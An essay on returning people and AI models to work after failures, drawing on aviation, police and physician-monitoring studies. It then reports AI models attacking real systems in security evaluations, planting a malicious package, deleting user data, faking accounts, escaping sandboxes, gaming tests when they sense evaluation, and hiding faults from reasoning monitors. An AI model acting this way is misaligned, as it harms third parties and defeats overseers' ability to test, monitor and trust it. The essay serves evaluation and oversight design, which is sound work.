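The rules required him to stop flying and consult an aviation doctor. BEA gives several reasons why he might not have done so. His illness may have impaired his ability to recognise that he was unfit. He had also borrowed about €41,000 for his training and would have lost his income and the career he wanted. The airline's insurance would have paid him a single sum of €58,799 if he became permanently unfit, but he had no cover for lost earnings. In a December 2014 email, he wrote that the condition on his certificate was making such cover difficult to get, so a condition meant to guard against a relapse increased the financial loss he faced if he admitted one.

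His doctors probably knew he was a pilot, but none of them told the authorities. German doctors could go to prison for up to a year for breaching confidentiality. The law made an exception for averting imminent danger, but gave no clear guidance on when a sick pilot posed such a danger. BEA thinks the doctors probably assumed that a patient with a sick note would stay at home.

His colleagues noticed nothing either, although he flew on 35 days between December and the crash. On the outbound flight that morning, about two hours before the crash, he repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet while alone in the cockpit. BEA says this may have been a rehearsal. The flight recorder stored the settings, which were the clearest warning, but nobody was monitoring it. French controllers' screens did not show the settings, and the aircraft was already descending normally.

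### When the second pilot is no protection

BEA also examined the "1% rule", which some European countries use to decide whether a pilot with a medical condition can fly. Under this rule, the chance that the condition incapacitates the pilot should be no more than 1% a year. The calculation starts from an acceptable rate of one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour:

- Pilot failure may account for a tenth of that risk, and medical incapacitation for a tenth of pilot failure, leaving 10⁻⁹ per hour.
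- Incapacitation is assumed to be dangerous only in critical phases, at most a tenth of the flight, so the limit rises to 10⁻⁸.
- A second pilot fails to take over at most once in 100 times, so the limit rises again to 10⁻⁶.
- A year has roughly 10⁴ hours, which gives 10⁻², or 1% a year.

The third step depends on the second pilot being able to help. That is a reasonable assumption if one pilot has a heart attack, but not if he has locked the other out. The BEA therefore argued that the limit for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01% a year. It doubted that more thorough psychiatric checks could achieve this.

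BEA recommended defined follow-up for pilots with a history of mental illness, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and measures to reduce financial hardship for pilots who lose their licences. These recommendations address the failures in the case, but BEA had no data showing how many crashes they would prevent. It did not recommend full psychiatric testing for every pilot, because serious psychosis is rare and hard to predict, and pilots can hide it.

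There is better evidence that pilots hide illness when reporting it would ground them. An American advisory service reviewed calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised medication. About 60% said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, and 15% would take it without telling the regulator. The remaining 25% planned to stop flying and get treatment. Pilots who call an advice line may not be typical, but the figures suggest that a strict rule can leave a regulator knowing less about pilots' health.

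Australia has allowed some pilots to fly on antidepressants since 1987. A study of 481 certificate holders who took them found 18 accidents and 113 incidents, compared with 15 and 131 in a matched group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Accidents were too few to rule out a modest increase in risk, but the study supports letting people work under supervision when they would otherwise work without disclosing their condition.

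### Designing an evaluation for an AI system

Before testing begins, a developer should write down what the system did wrong and what the evaluation has to find out. The question should be specific enough to test, such as "Does the model still try to get round a security scanner that blocks it?" rather than "Is the model safe?" A specific question is also harder to change after seeing the results. Being specific about what went wrong also shows when testing the model is the wrong remedy, as when the incident happened because staff ignored an alarm.

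The examiner needs the full record, including earlier incidents, near misses, failed tests and changes to the training. A developer that gives an outside tester only the repaired model and a summary of the latest incident repeats Newark's mistake. Testers should list in their report what they asked for and did not receive.

A developer should not be able to keep hiring testers until one approves the system. Suppose each test wrongly passes a dangerous system 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of three tests passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The developer should therefore register every test in advance and disclose every result. The testers' pay and future work should not depend on the outcome, so someone other than the developer probably has to choose them.

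A finding of fitness should also specify the job it covers. A model may be fit to answer coding questions in a closed environment but not to run commands on a company's network, and a finding of "fit" alone would not distinguish the two. The approval should cover a particular version with particular tools, permissions and users.

That approval should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changes the system or new evidence appears. The co-pilot's certificate had an expiry date and a condition, but both failed because the date was too far off and the condition relied on him to report a relapse. For an AI system, someone outside the team that wants it running should watch for the agreed warning signs. The approval should also expire automatically. According to BEA, a nuclear worker's access card at the French electricity company EDF stops working when the worker's medical certificate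 lapses. A developer could make a model's access to tools lapse in the same way.

Customers and contractors may see a fault before the developer does but stay silent because they signed a confidentiality agreement or need the product. Contracts should let them report safety problems to whoever approved the return. The developer's staff also need to be able to report a relapse without losing their jobs or bonuses. EDF moves unfit workers to other posts on the same pay. Its doctors told BEA that employees feel free to report illness, but gave no figures.

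The flaw in the 1% rule also applies to AI safeguards. If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 harmful actions, a developer might accept a model that attempts 100 times as many as would be acceptable without the monitor. This is justified only if the monitor catches the failure in question at the same rate. A model that has learned to evade the monitor is like a pilot who has locked the other pilot out of the cockpit, and the developer should not count the monitor as protection against that model.

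### Where the comparison fails

A developer can keep running a rejected model in a closed environment to see whether the evaluation was right, whereas a police department cannot ethically keep an officer judged unfit on patrol to check the examiner's decision. If the model behaves well in thousands of realistic tasks, the evaluation may have been too strict. The developer can also put models with known faults through the evaluation and count how many pass, which gives the error rate that police researchers lack.

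Developers can also log everything a model does. No medical confidentiality prevents an examiner from reading those logs, although customers' privacy may limit access to some. An examiner can also look at the model's internal activity rather than relying only on its answers. Both methods are imperfect, and even complete logs are useful only if somebody checks them in time, as the altitude settings on the outbound flight show.

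People may hide symptoms to protect their income or career. Those motives do not carry over directly to a model, but training can reward it for passing tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Evaluators should therefore not treat a model's assurance that it has changed as evidence that it is fit to return to deployment.

Examiners can also work on identical copies of a model. When two psychologists disagree about an officer, the officer may have been tired on one day or more guarded with one of them. A developer can give several teams the same version of a model, with the same tools and records, and repeat the tests until random variation is small. Any remaining disagreement comes mostly from the examiners and their methods, so the developer can use it to judge how much to trust a single verdict.

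## What happened when officers and doctors went back to work

Few studies follow people after a fitness evaluation, but researchers have tracked fired police officers who were hired by another agency and doctors who resumed practice after addiction treatment. Florida agencies later fired these officers about twice as often as they fired other experienced hires. The doctors returned under contracts requiring years of random drug tests, and most were still licensed and working after five years. The contrast is a reason to attach conditions to a return, although the two groups differ in too many ways to show how much the conditions helped.

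### Fired officers who found new police jobs

*The Wandering Officer* (Grunwald and Rappaport, 2020) used employment records for 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over about 30 years. It defines a wandering officer as a full-time officer who was previously fired from a full-time police or corrections job at another Florida agency. About 1,100 of them were working in Florida in an average year, just under 3% of all officers. Almost 800 had been fired for misconduct and the rest for other reasons, such as poor performance.

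Only 17% of officers whose last job had ended in a firing found another full-time police job in Florida, compared with 39% of officers who left with no firing on their record. Those who returned had to persuade a new employer to hire them, which should have screened out some of the worst officers.

The table shows how the officers did in their next job. The complaints are allegations of serious misconduct, such as excessive force or lying in court, that reached the state licensing board, usually after the officer's own agency had upheld them.

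| Officer's history when hired | Fired from the new job | Fired within three years | Complaints per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired from last job | 18.4% | 11.2% | 0.13 |
| Fired from an earlier job | 14.7% | 7.5% | 0.12 |
| Experienced, never fired | 8.7% | 4.5% | 0.07 |
| New to policing | 10.5% | 5.8% | 0.08 |

Agencies in some areas may fire more officers in general. To allow for this, Grunwald and Rappaport compared each wandering officer with other officers whom agencies within 50 miles hired in the following 90 days. In this comparison, agencies fired 18.6% of the officers who had lost their last job and 10.8% of the others. The basic result did not change when they also matched agencies by spending per officer.

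Grunwald and Rappaport think the most likely explanation for the gap is that wandering officers behave worse. New employers might also catch more misconduct because they watch officers with bad records more closely. But state officials opened about a third of the complaints, for example after an arrest or news report, and wandering officers drew roughly twice as many of those too. The gap also appeared in small agencies, which probably have less capacity to watch anyone, and it was smaller but still present in the fourth to seventh years of the job.

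More than 80% of the wandering officers were not fired again. Some of them may still have committed misconduct, because firing an officer is difficult and much misconduct never leads to it. The records did not show how closely agencies supervised them. Grunwald and Rappaport advise agencies that hire such officers to consider closer monitoring, which suggests that such monitoring was not routine.

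An agency would find it hard to tell which fired officers are safer to hire. Officers who had left at least one job voluntarily since their firing did somewhat better than those who came straight from a firing, but they were still riskier than officers with no firing on record. Age, education, earlier complaints and the strictness of the new agency's hiring and training rules did not reliably predict who would fail.

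Some police agencies hire officers without knowing their history at other departments. Cleveland's police did not review the personnel file of Tim Loehmann, whose previous department had let him resign after a "dangerous loss of composure" during firearms training. He later shot and killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice. Other agencies know about an officer's past problems and hire him anyway. A Texas drug task force hired Tom Coleman even though its background check had turned up disciplinary problems. He then accused dozens of people of selling drugs. Courts convicted most of them, largely on his word alone, and the governor later pardoned them.

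The United States has a national index of officers who have lost their police licences, but most fired officers keep theirs, and some states consider contributing to the index a drain on resources. The equivalent databank for doctors covers more, including malpractice payments and certain disciplinary actions. Even a legal duty to report may achieve little. Illinois requires departments to notify the state when officers leave over serious misconduct, but by 2018 they had submitted only 26 names, and 10 of those officers had found other police jobs.

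### Officers who won their jobs back

Other officers return to the department that fired them. For *Fired/Rehired*, a Washington Post investigation, Kelly, Lowery and Rich (2017) asked the country's 55 largest municipal and county police forces for records, and 37 complied. Those forces had fired 1,881 officers for misconduct since 2006 and had to take back 451 of them (24%) after appeals. In most cases an arbitrator, typically a lawyer hired to review the decision, overruled the police chief.

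Departments fired and rehired eight of these officers more than once. This count is not a recurrence rate, because it omits officers who were not rehired after a second firing and any misconduct that did not lead to a firing.

In Washington, DC, arbitrators ordered the police department to rehire 39 officers, more than half of them because it had missed a deadline for finishing its investigation. One officer had been convicted of assault after a video showed him attacking a shoe store employee, but he got his job back because the department missed the deadline by seven days.

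Washington was not typical. In *Police Disciplinary Appeals*, Rushin (2019) argued that appeals are an underrated barrier to holding officers to account. *Police Arbitration* (Rushin, 2021) examined 624 arbitration decisions from 28 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Arbitrators reduced or overturned the punishment in 327 of them (52%) and reinstated the officer in 46% of firing cases. The reinstatement rate is higher than the Post's 24% partly because some fired officers never appeal and others settle before a hearing.

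Procedure was the only or main reason in 42 of the 327 cases (13%). Arbitrators more often decided that the evidence was too weak or, most commonly, that the punishment was too harsh given the offence, the officer's record or the punishments colleagues had received.

None of these reasons directly concerns what the officer will do next. Arbitrators typically ask whether the department punished similar behaviour in the same way and whether it warned the officer before the firing, according to The New York Times' *How Cities Lost Control of Police Discipline*. *Police Arbitration and the Public Interest* adds that the law does not require them to consider the public interest. Some of what they consider does bear on risk, since a long clean record is mildly reassuring and an ignored warning is a bad sign. But an arbitrator can find a punishment unfair without deciding whether the officer is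 safe.

A Seattle police officer punched a handcuffed woman who had kicked out at him, fracturing her eye socket. The police chief fired him in 2016, citing an earlier suspension for releasing a domestic violence suspect who then went home and killed his roommate. The chief wrote, "I cannot take the risk of affording you further opportunity". An arbitrator agreed that the punch was unjustified but called firing "too severe a penalty" and substituted a 15-day suspension. A judge later reversed the arbitrator's decision, which Rushin describes as very rare.

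Police unions argue that appeals protect officers from chiefs who fire people under public or political pressure, and that some of the 451 should never have lost their jobs. That is a good reason to have appeals. But officers who did nothing wrong are not cases of return after misconduct, and the 451 include both dangerous officers and wrongly fired ones, in unknown proportions.

In San Antonio, the police fired an officer after complaints, including one that he had challenged an arrested man to fight for his release. An arbitrator reduced the penalty to two suspensions and a last-chance agreement. The officer's car camera then recorded him making much the same offer to another man. The department fired him again, and an arbitrator again reinstated him, this time with a 45-day suspension. The last-chance agreement had specified the consequence in advance, but an arbitrator had the power to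 set it aside.

Oregon has since limited that power. Departments there must set a range of punishments for each kind of misconduct, and an arbitrator who agrees that the misconduct happened cannot change a punishment that falls within the range.

Neither Rushin nor Kelly and colleagues measured how officers behaved after reinstatement, and Grunwald and Rappaport left reinstated officers out of their comparisons. Individual cases such as San Antonio's show that some offend again, but not how many.

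### Doctors who returned under supervision

In most US states, a physician health programme oversees doctors with drug or alcohol problems. *How are addicted physicians treated?* (2009), a national survey of the programmes' directors, reports that the programmes manage doctors' care and monitoring but do not provide treatment themselves. Their authority comes from licensing boards, state law and contracts. The contract usually requires a doctor to complete treatment and then five years of monitoring, and the programme takes no further action as long as the doctor keeps to it.

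*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed all 904 doctors with substance use disorders who entered 16 of these programmes between September 1995 and September 2001. Most (78%) began with residential treatment, which lasted 72 days on average, and then had months of outpatient care. The others went straight to outpatient care. A doctor who made good progress could return to supervised work about six months after starting.

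Doctors then had to phone their programme every workday to find out whether it had randomly selected them for a drug test. Programmes tested them about four times a month at first and once or twice a month later, usually for around 20 substances. Staff watched the doctor produce the sample about 75% of the time. Monitors also visited workplaces unannounced.

A first relapse rarely ended a career. Programmes usually reassessed the doctor, tested more often or intensified the treatment, and 42% of them also reported the relapse to a licensing board, hospital or other body. A second relapse almost always led to a formal report to the licensing board, which could restrict the doctor's practice, or suspend or revoke the licence. *Setting the Standard for Recovery* (2009), a companion paper, describes the consequences as "swift and significant".

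The researchers lost track of 102 doctors who moved out of their programme's area. Of the other 802 doctors, 631 (79%) were licensed and working five years after signing, 87 had lost their licences, 28 had retired and 30 had died. The other 26 had unknown outcomes.

The drug tests look similarly encouraging. Among the 647 doctors who completed their contracts or had them extended, 81% never tested positive, over an average of 94 tests each. Of the 126 who tested positive, 33 did so again. The records link 10 of the 159 incidents to medical practice, such as being on duty or on call. They include one case of harm to a patient, but would miss less obvious harm.

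But the 81% leaves out 155 doctors who failed the programme, including 48 who lost their licences over a serious relapse. Adding those 48 raises the known relapse rate from 19% of the 647 to at least 22% of the 802. If none of the 102 missing doctors were licensed and working, the share who were would fall from 79% to 70%. That is probably too low, because 78 of the missing doctors had transferred to another state's programme, generally in good standing. The other 24 left without telling anyone.

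Random tests also miss some drug use. Suppose a programme tests a doctor on an average of two of the 21 workdays in a month, and a drug stays detectable for two workdays. The chance of catching a single use is 1 − (19/21)², or about 18%. If the doctor uses the drug once a week for 13 weeks, the chance of at least one positive test rises to about 93%. Consistently negative tests are therefore good evidence against regular use, but weaker evidence against an isolated lapse.

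Later papers divided the same doctors by specialty. *Psychiatrists With Substance Use Disorders* found that the 55 psychiatrists did about as well as the rest. *Anesthesiologists with substance use disorders* (2009) notes that experts disagree about whether anaesthetists should return to their specialty, where they handle strong opioids every day. Because these papers reuse the original cohort, they do not independently confirm its results. They also cover the same five years, so they cannot show how doctors fare once monitoring ends. Sixty-seven doctors chose to continue being monitored after completing their contracts, usually to protect against relapse.

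### Coercion and selection

Few of the doctors can have joined entirely by choice. A licensing board, hospital, insurer or other body had formally required 55% of them to enter a programme. Families, colleagues or employers had pressed the other 45% to enter, implying that formal action would follow if they refused. This pressure may be part of why the programmes work, but it also gives a misdiagnosed doctor a strong reason to sign the contract and accept years of testing. Six of the doctors died by suicide while in a programme. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the programmes raised or lowered that number.

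McLellan and colleagues could use only the 16 programmes that kept suitable electronic records, and they acknowledge that these may have been among the best funded or best led. One of the researchers worked for Alabama's programme for doctors, and each programme's own records staff collected the data, though the researchers trained and monitored them. The study relied on laboratory results and official records, which reduces the risk of flattering interpretation but does not remove it.

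### Why the two groups cannot be compared directly

Agencies again fired 18.4% of officers who had recently been fired, and 19% of the doctors who stayed in their programmes tested positive at least once. These similar figures do not show that the two groups were equally likely to relapse. The doctors' figure comes from dozens of tests per person and includes relapses that harmed nobody, while the officers' figure counts only misconduct or poor performance serious enough to get them fired. Police departments would almost certainly have found more misconduct if they had looked for it as hard as the programmes looked for drugs.

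The people and their problems also differed. Addiction has established treatments and a laboratory test, but no test detects a tendency to use excessive force. Doctors have unusually well-paid careers to protect. They also received treatment, support and testing while under threat of losing their licences, so nobody can say how much the testing contributed.

McLellan and colleagues point out that 40–60% of ordinary patients relapse within six months of completing addiction treatment. The doctors' results look impressive by comparison, but ordinary patients often have less money, less support and less to lose. A fair test would randomly assign returning doctors to frequent or occasional monitoring and check both groups for relapse in the same way.

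### Conditions for returning an AI system

This evidence supports attaching conditions to an AI system's return, more as a sensible precaution than a proven remedy. The conditions have to bind the developer, because a model has no licence or salary to lose. The doctors' programmes extended some contracts because the doctor relapsed and others because the doctor failed to meet requirements such as attending group meetings. A developer that stops supplying logs or postpones an agreed test should likewise be supervised for longer, even if nobody has seen a new incident.

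The programmes reduced testing over time if the results were good. Time alone is a poor basis for reducing checks on an AI system, because a model used by a few hundred people for six months may handle fewer risky tasks than it would in one day of general use. The developer should reduce monitoring only after the model has done a set amount of relevant work. Someone other than the team that repaired the model should judge whether the repair has lasted, just as the doctors' programmes leave treatment to others.

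Unpredictable checks make it harder for a developer to prepare for an inspection, but the doctors' random drug tests are not simple to copy for an AI system. A drug test works even when the doctor knows it is happening, because the sample can reveal earlier drug use. A test question shows only how a model behaves at that moment. The closest equivalent to a drug test is therefore to examine randomly chosen stored records of the model's real work, alongside the other monitoring.

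Before the system returns, the developer should also agree how it will respond if the fault recurs. It might add checks and investigate again after a minor recurrence, remove some permissions after a second, and withdraw the system immediately after a dangerous one. If every recurrence meant a permanent shutdown, staff would have a strong reason not to report small ones. The developer should still be less tolerant than the doctors' programmes were, because a fault in one copy of a model is probably in every copy, whereas one doctor's relapse is weak evidence about other doctors. As San Antonio's last-chance agreement showed, a fixed response does little good if someone can waive it afterwards. Any exception should need approval from someone who does not benefit from keeping the system running.

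The incident record should follow the model when another company licenses it, or when the developer builds it into a new product or trains a successor from it. Otherwise a developer could quietly retire a model and bring back the same weights under a new name, much as an officer can resign before a department finishes its case. Whoever takes over the model should get the full record that an examiner needs, plus details of the repair and any conditions still in force. An index limited to the most serious outcomes would miss most of the history, as the police licence index does. The developer should give instructions for triggering the fault only to companies that run the model, because they could help attackers.

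The Texas task force had the warning about Coleman and hired him anyway, so passing on the record is not enough. A company that takes over a model with a known incident should have to test its own product for the fault behind that incident and explain in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This matters most for small companies. Florida's fired officers tended to move to smaller agencies with less money, and a company that takes on a withdrawn model because it is cheap may be the least able to monitor it.

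## Testing and monitoring a repaired model

Before returning a repaired model to deployment, a developer should replay the incident, test the model on variations of it that were not used in the repair, look for related failures, and check that the repair has not caused new problems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of tests like these, which it ran after several of its models broke into other organisations' systems. The tests compared newer models with the ones involved, but a reviewer deciding whether to bring back a withdrawn model would need much the same evidence.

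### What Anthropic was investigating

All the incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises, and a misconfiguration in them gave the models internet access, although Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had none.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6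 also broke into outside systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the incidents known at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought that the models had also dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet and been reckless in pursuing their task. Closing the internet connection would have been most of the repair under the July diagnosis, but the September diagnosis meant that the models needed retraining too.

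### Finding all the incidents

Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had found three by the next day. None of the affected organisations it reached had noticed anything.

That search covered 141,006 evaluation runs, but it relied on an AI agent and missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They included the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

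Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others that were as serious.

A developer needs a search like this before designing the repair, because it cannot build a test from an incident it has not found. But even a huge search can miss some kinds of harm. Anthropic's first pass set aside 98% of the transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access, so it would probably have missed any harm a model did without going online. The search also relied on Claude to review the work of other Claude models, and Claude may share some of their blind spots.

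### Replaying the incident

In a replay test, the developer restores a recorded session up to a chosen point, lets the model continue from there, and repeats this many times. Anthropic also edited some of the records before replaying them to see what would have made the model stop. These edits showed that two models that had behaved similarly needed different repairs.

When Anthropic added evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

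Training a model to recognise the real internet would probably have done little to prevent the Opus 4.7 incident, because the model had already described its target as real and further proof made no difference. Permission did make a difference. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

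The edits also showed that an instruction can lose much of its effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it which systems were in scope just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original session ran to nearly 1,900 actions, so a developer that tested the reminder only right after giving it would have badly overestimated the protection.

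Anthropic then put newer models into the same sessions just before the harmful step. The table shows how often each one declined to go ahead on its next turn. Most of the figures are approximate.

| Model continuing the session | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model originally involved | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 48% |
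| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 almost always went ahead on the research model's incident. A developer that replayed only the Mythos 5 incident would have missed this and concluded that Opus 5 no longer had the fault. Mythos 5.1 was never perfect but did fairly well on all three incidents, which is probably a better sign.

Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. The research model stopped its attack on its own once it realised the target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as one reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic reran the session from that moment, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns.

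Anthropic warns that these percentages don't predict how often a newer model would cause such an incident. Each rerun placed the model in the middle of an attack that another model had begun, and most reruns covered a single turn. Opus 5 might never have started the attack, or it might have declined once and resumed the attack ten turns later.

### What the 82% measures

Anthropic built new exercises on a simulated internet to see how models behave from the start of a task. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

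The 82% is therefore not the chance that Mythos 5 would repeat the PyPI attack, let alone misbehave in ordinary use. An AI auditor created each environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which Anthropic thinks pushed the rates up. Nobody knows how often real users set a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had also described the systems or people it met as fake, which was correct in the simulation but had been wrong in the original incident.

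A test on the real internet gave a much lower figure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. The 21% and the 82% come from different tasks and count different things, so the lower figure does not show that the higher one is wrong. The gap does show how much such a rate depends on the set-up.

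The simulation is more useful for comparing models that faced the same exercises. If each model had 150 runs, the margin of error is about 6 to 8 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but not the gap between either of them and Mythos 5. The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but a model that still does something severely harmful in a third of such runs should not do security work unsupervised.

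### Related failures

The underlying fault may also appear in work unlike the incident. Anthropic therefore gave its models software engineering, data and operations tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried in 70%, so the fault predates Mythos 5 and is not limited to security exercises.

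Another scenario drew on the Hugging Face break-in. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but that result alone could have meant that the test was too easy to pass. Anthropic also ran a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards, and that model attacked in 38% of runs. The test can therefore catch a faulty model, and a developer should want the same assurance about any test that a repaired model passes.

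Mythos 5 also passed the Hugging Face scenario, even though it had attacked real systems and did badly in the other two. If Anthropic had relied on that scenario alone, it would have cleared its most troublesome model.

### What else the repair changed

A model retrained to be more cautious may refuse harmless work, abandon difficult tasks too early or get worse at something unrelated. The developer should therefore run its usual safety and performance tests as well as the new ones. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the incident scenarios, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports mixed results relative to Mythos 5 on the standard safety tests, which cover areas such as prohibited requests, users' wellbeing and bias.

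Mythos 5.1 also had the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had released. A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if each failure does more damage, so the developer should test what the model can do as well as what it tends to do. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" with this release. The incidents had made the company less certain of its assessments, and the newer model's better scores did not restore that confidence.

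Worry about side effects can also lead a developer to drop a useful repair. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 both with and without early versions of impossible tasks that rewarded the model for stopping. It had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

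Anthropic now says that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. It no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness, and it believes their absence probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The comparison was too imprecise to detect a small loss of safety, while the gain in usability was obvious to everyone who tried the model. A developer weighing a repair against its side effects should run enough safety tests to detect the smallest change it would care about. With fewer tests, a result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the tests could not detect a change of that size.

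### Does the improvement last outside the test?

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Newer models may do better on scenarios based on the incidents because they have learned to handle a familiar kind of case. Anthropic has made these scenarios a standard part of its pre-release testing. If it adjusts the training each time a model does badly on them, later models will improve on them whether or not they improve elsewhere.

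There is some evidence of a more general improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the same weakened sandbox, so the change was not limited to one model. Anthropic also wrote a new test of biased reasoning, its term for explaining away evidence or rules that would block a task. The test has 12 scenarios, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely when it trained those models, so it could not have tuned them to the test. However, it based the scenarios on situations in which Mythos 5 and other models had shown biased reasoning, which may make Mythos 5 look worse by comparison.

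A developer can guard against overfitting by setting aside some of its incident scenarios before the repair begins, ideally leaving them with an outside tester who does not reveal them. The reserved scenarios should differ in ways that could matter, such as task type, session length, available tools, and whether an honest solution exists. Once the developer has used a scenario to adjust the model, a pass on that scenario shows only that the known fault has not come back.

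### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic said that the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and that this made real-world behaviour harder to predict.

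A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own review, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

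A model that recognises a simulation may behave worse or better as a result. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation only when they described something about it as fake, so a more convincing simulation might have produced less harm. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports the opposite effect in one environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment measured behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can treat a simulation as a place where nobody gets hurt or as a test of its behaviour. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

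An overall pass rate cannot show whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 96 of 100 runs and misbehaves in 3. If all 3 failures are among the 4 runs without voiced suspicion, the model misbehaves in 75% of those runs. If all 3 are among the other 96, the model behaved well in all 4 runs without voiced suspicion, but 4 runs are far too few to be reassuring. Developers should report the two groups separately and make their tests more realistic until there are enough runs without voiced suspicion to judge.

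According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested. Several methods could help settle the question, but none is decisive.

The easiest way to check whether a repaired model behaves differently when tested is to repeat peralice's comparison, running the same task with and without a cue that it is a test. If the model's behaviour hardly changes, the developer has more reason to trust its other test results. However, this only measures sensitivity to an obvious cue, and the model may pick up on subtler ones.

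A better method is to build tests from real use. OpenAI recommends that evaluations match the mix and length of sessions expected in deployment. A developer can take stored sessions, remove private information, and have the repaired model continue them with simulated tools. These tests include the messy instructions and half-finished files of real work, which are hard to invent. The simulated tools can still reveal that the session is a test, particularly if it is long.

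When a model misbehaves in a test run while saying that nothing is real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise treating the run as important evidence of an alignment failure. When AISI simulated the incident involving Mythos 5, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Their advice is a sensible rule for deciding whether to return a model to deployment, because a model that attacks whenever it judges a situation to be fake is safe only if its judgement is reliable, and Mythos 5's judgement was unreliable during the PyPI incident.

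### When the repair hides the symptom

Retraining can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault without removing it. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer retrains it with a penalty based on the content of that reasoning. Afterwards the model still takes 40 shortcuts but mentions only 10. A developer that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think it had removed two-thirds of the problem.

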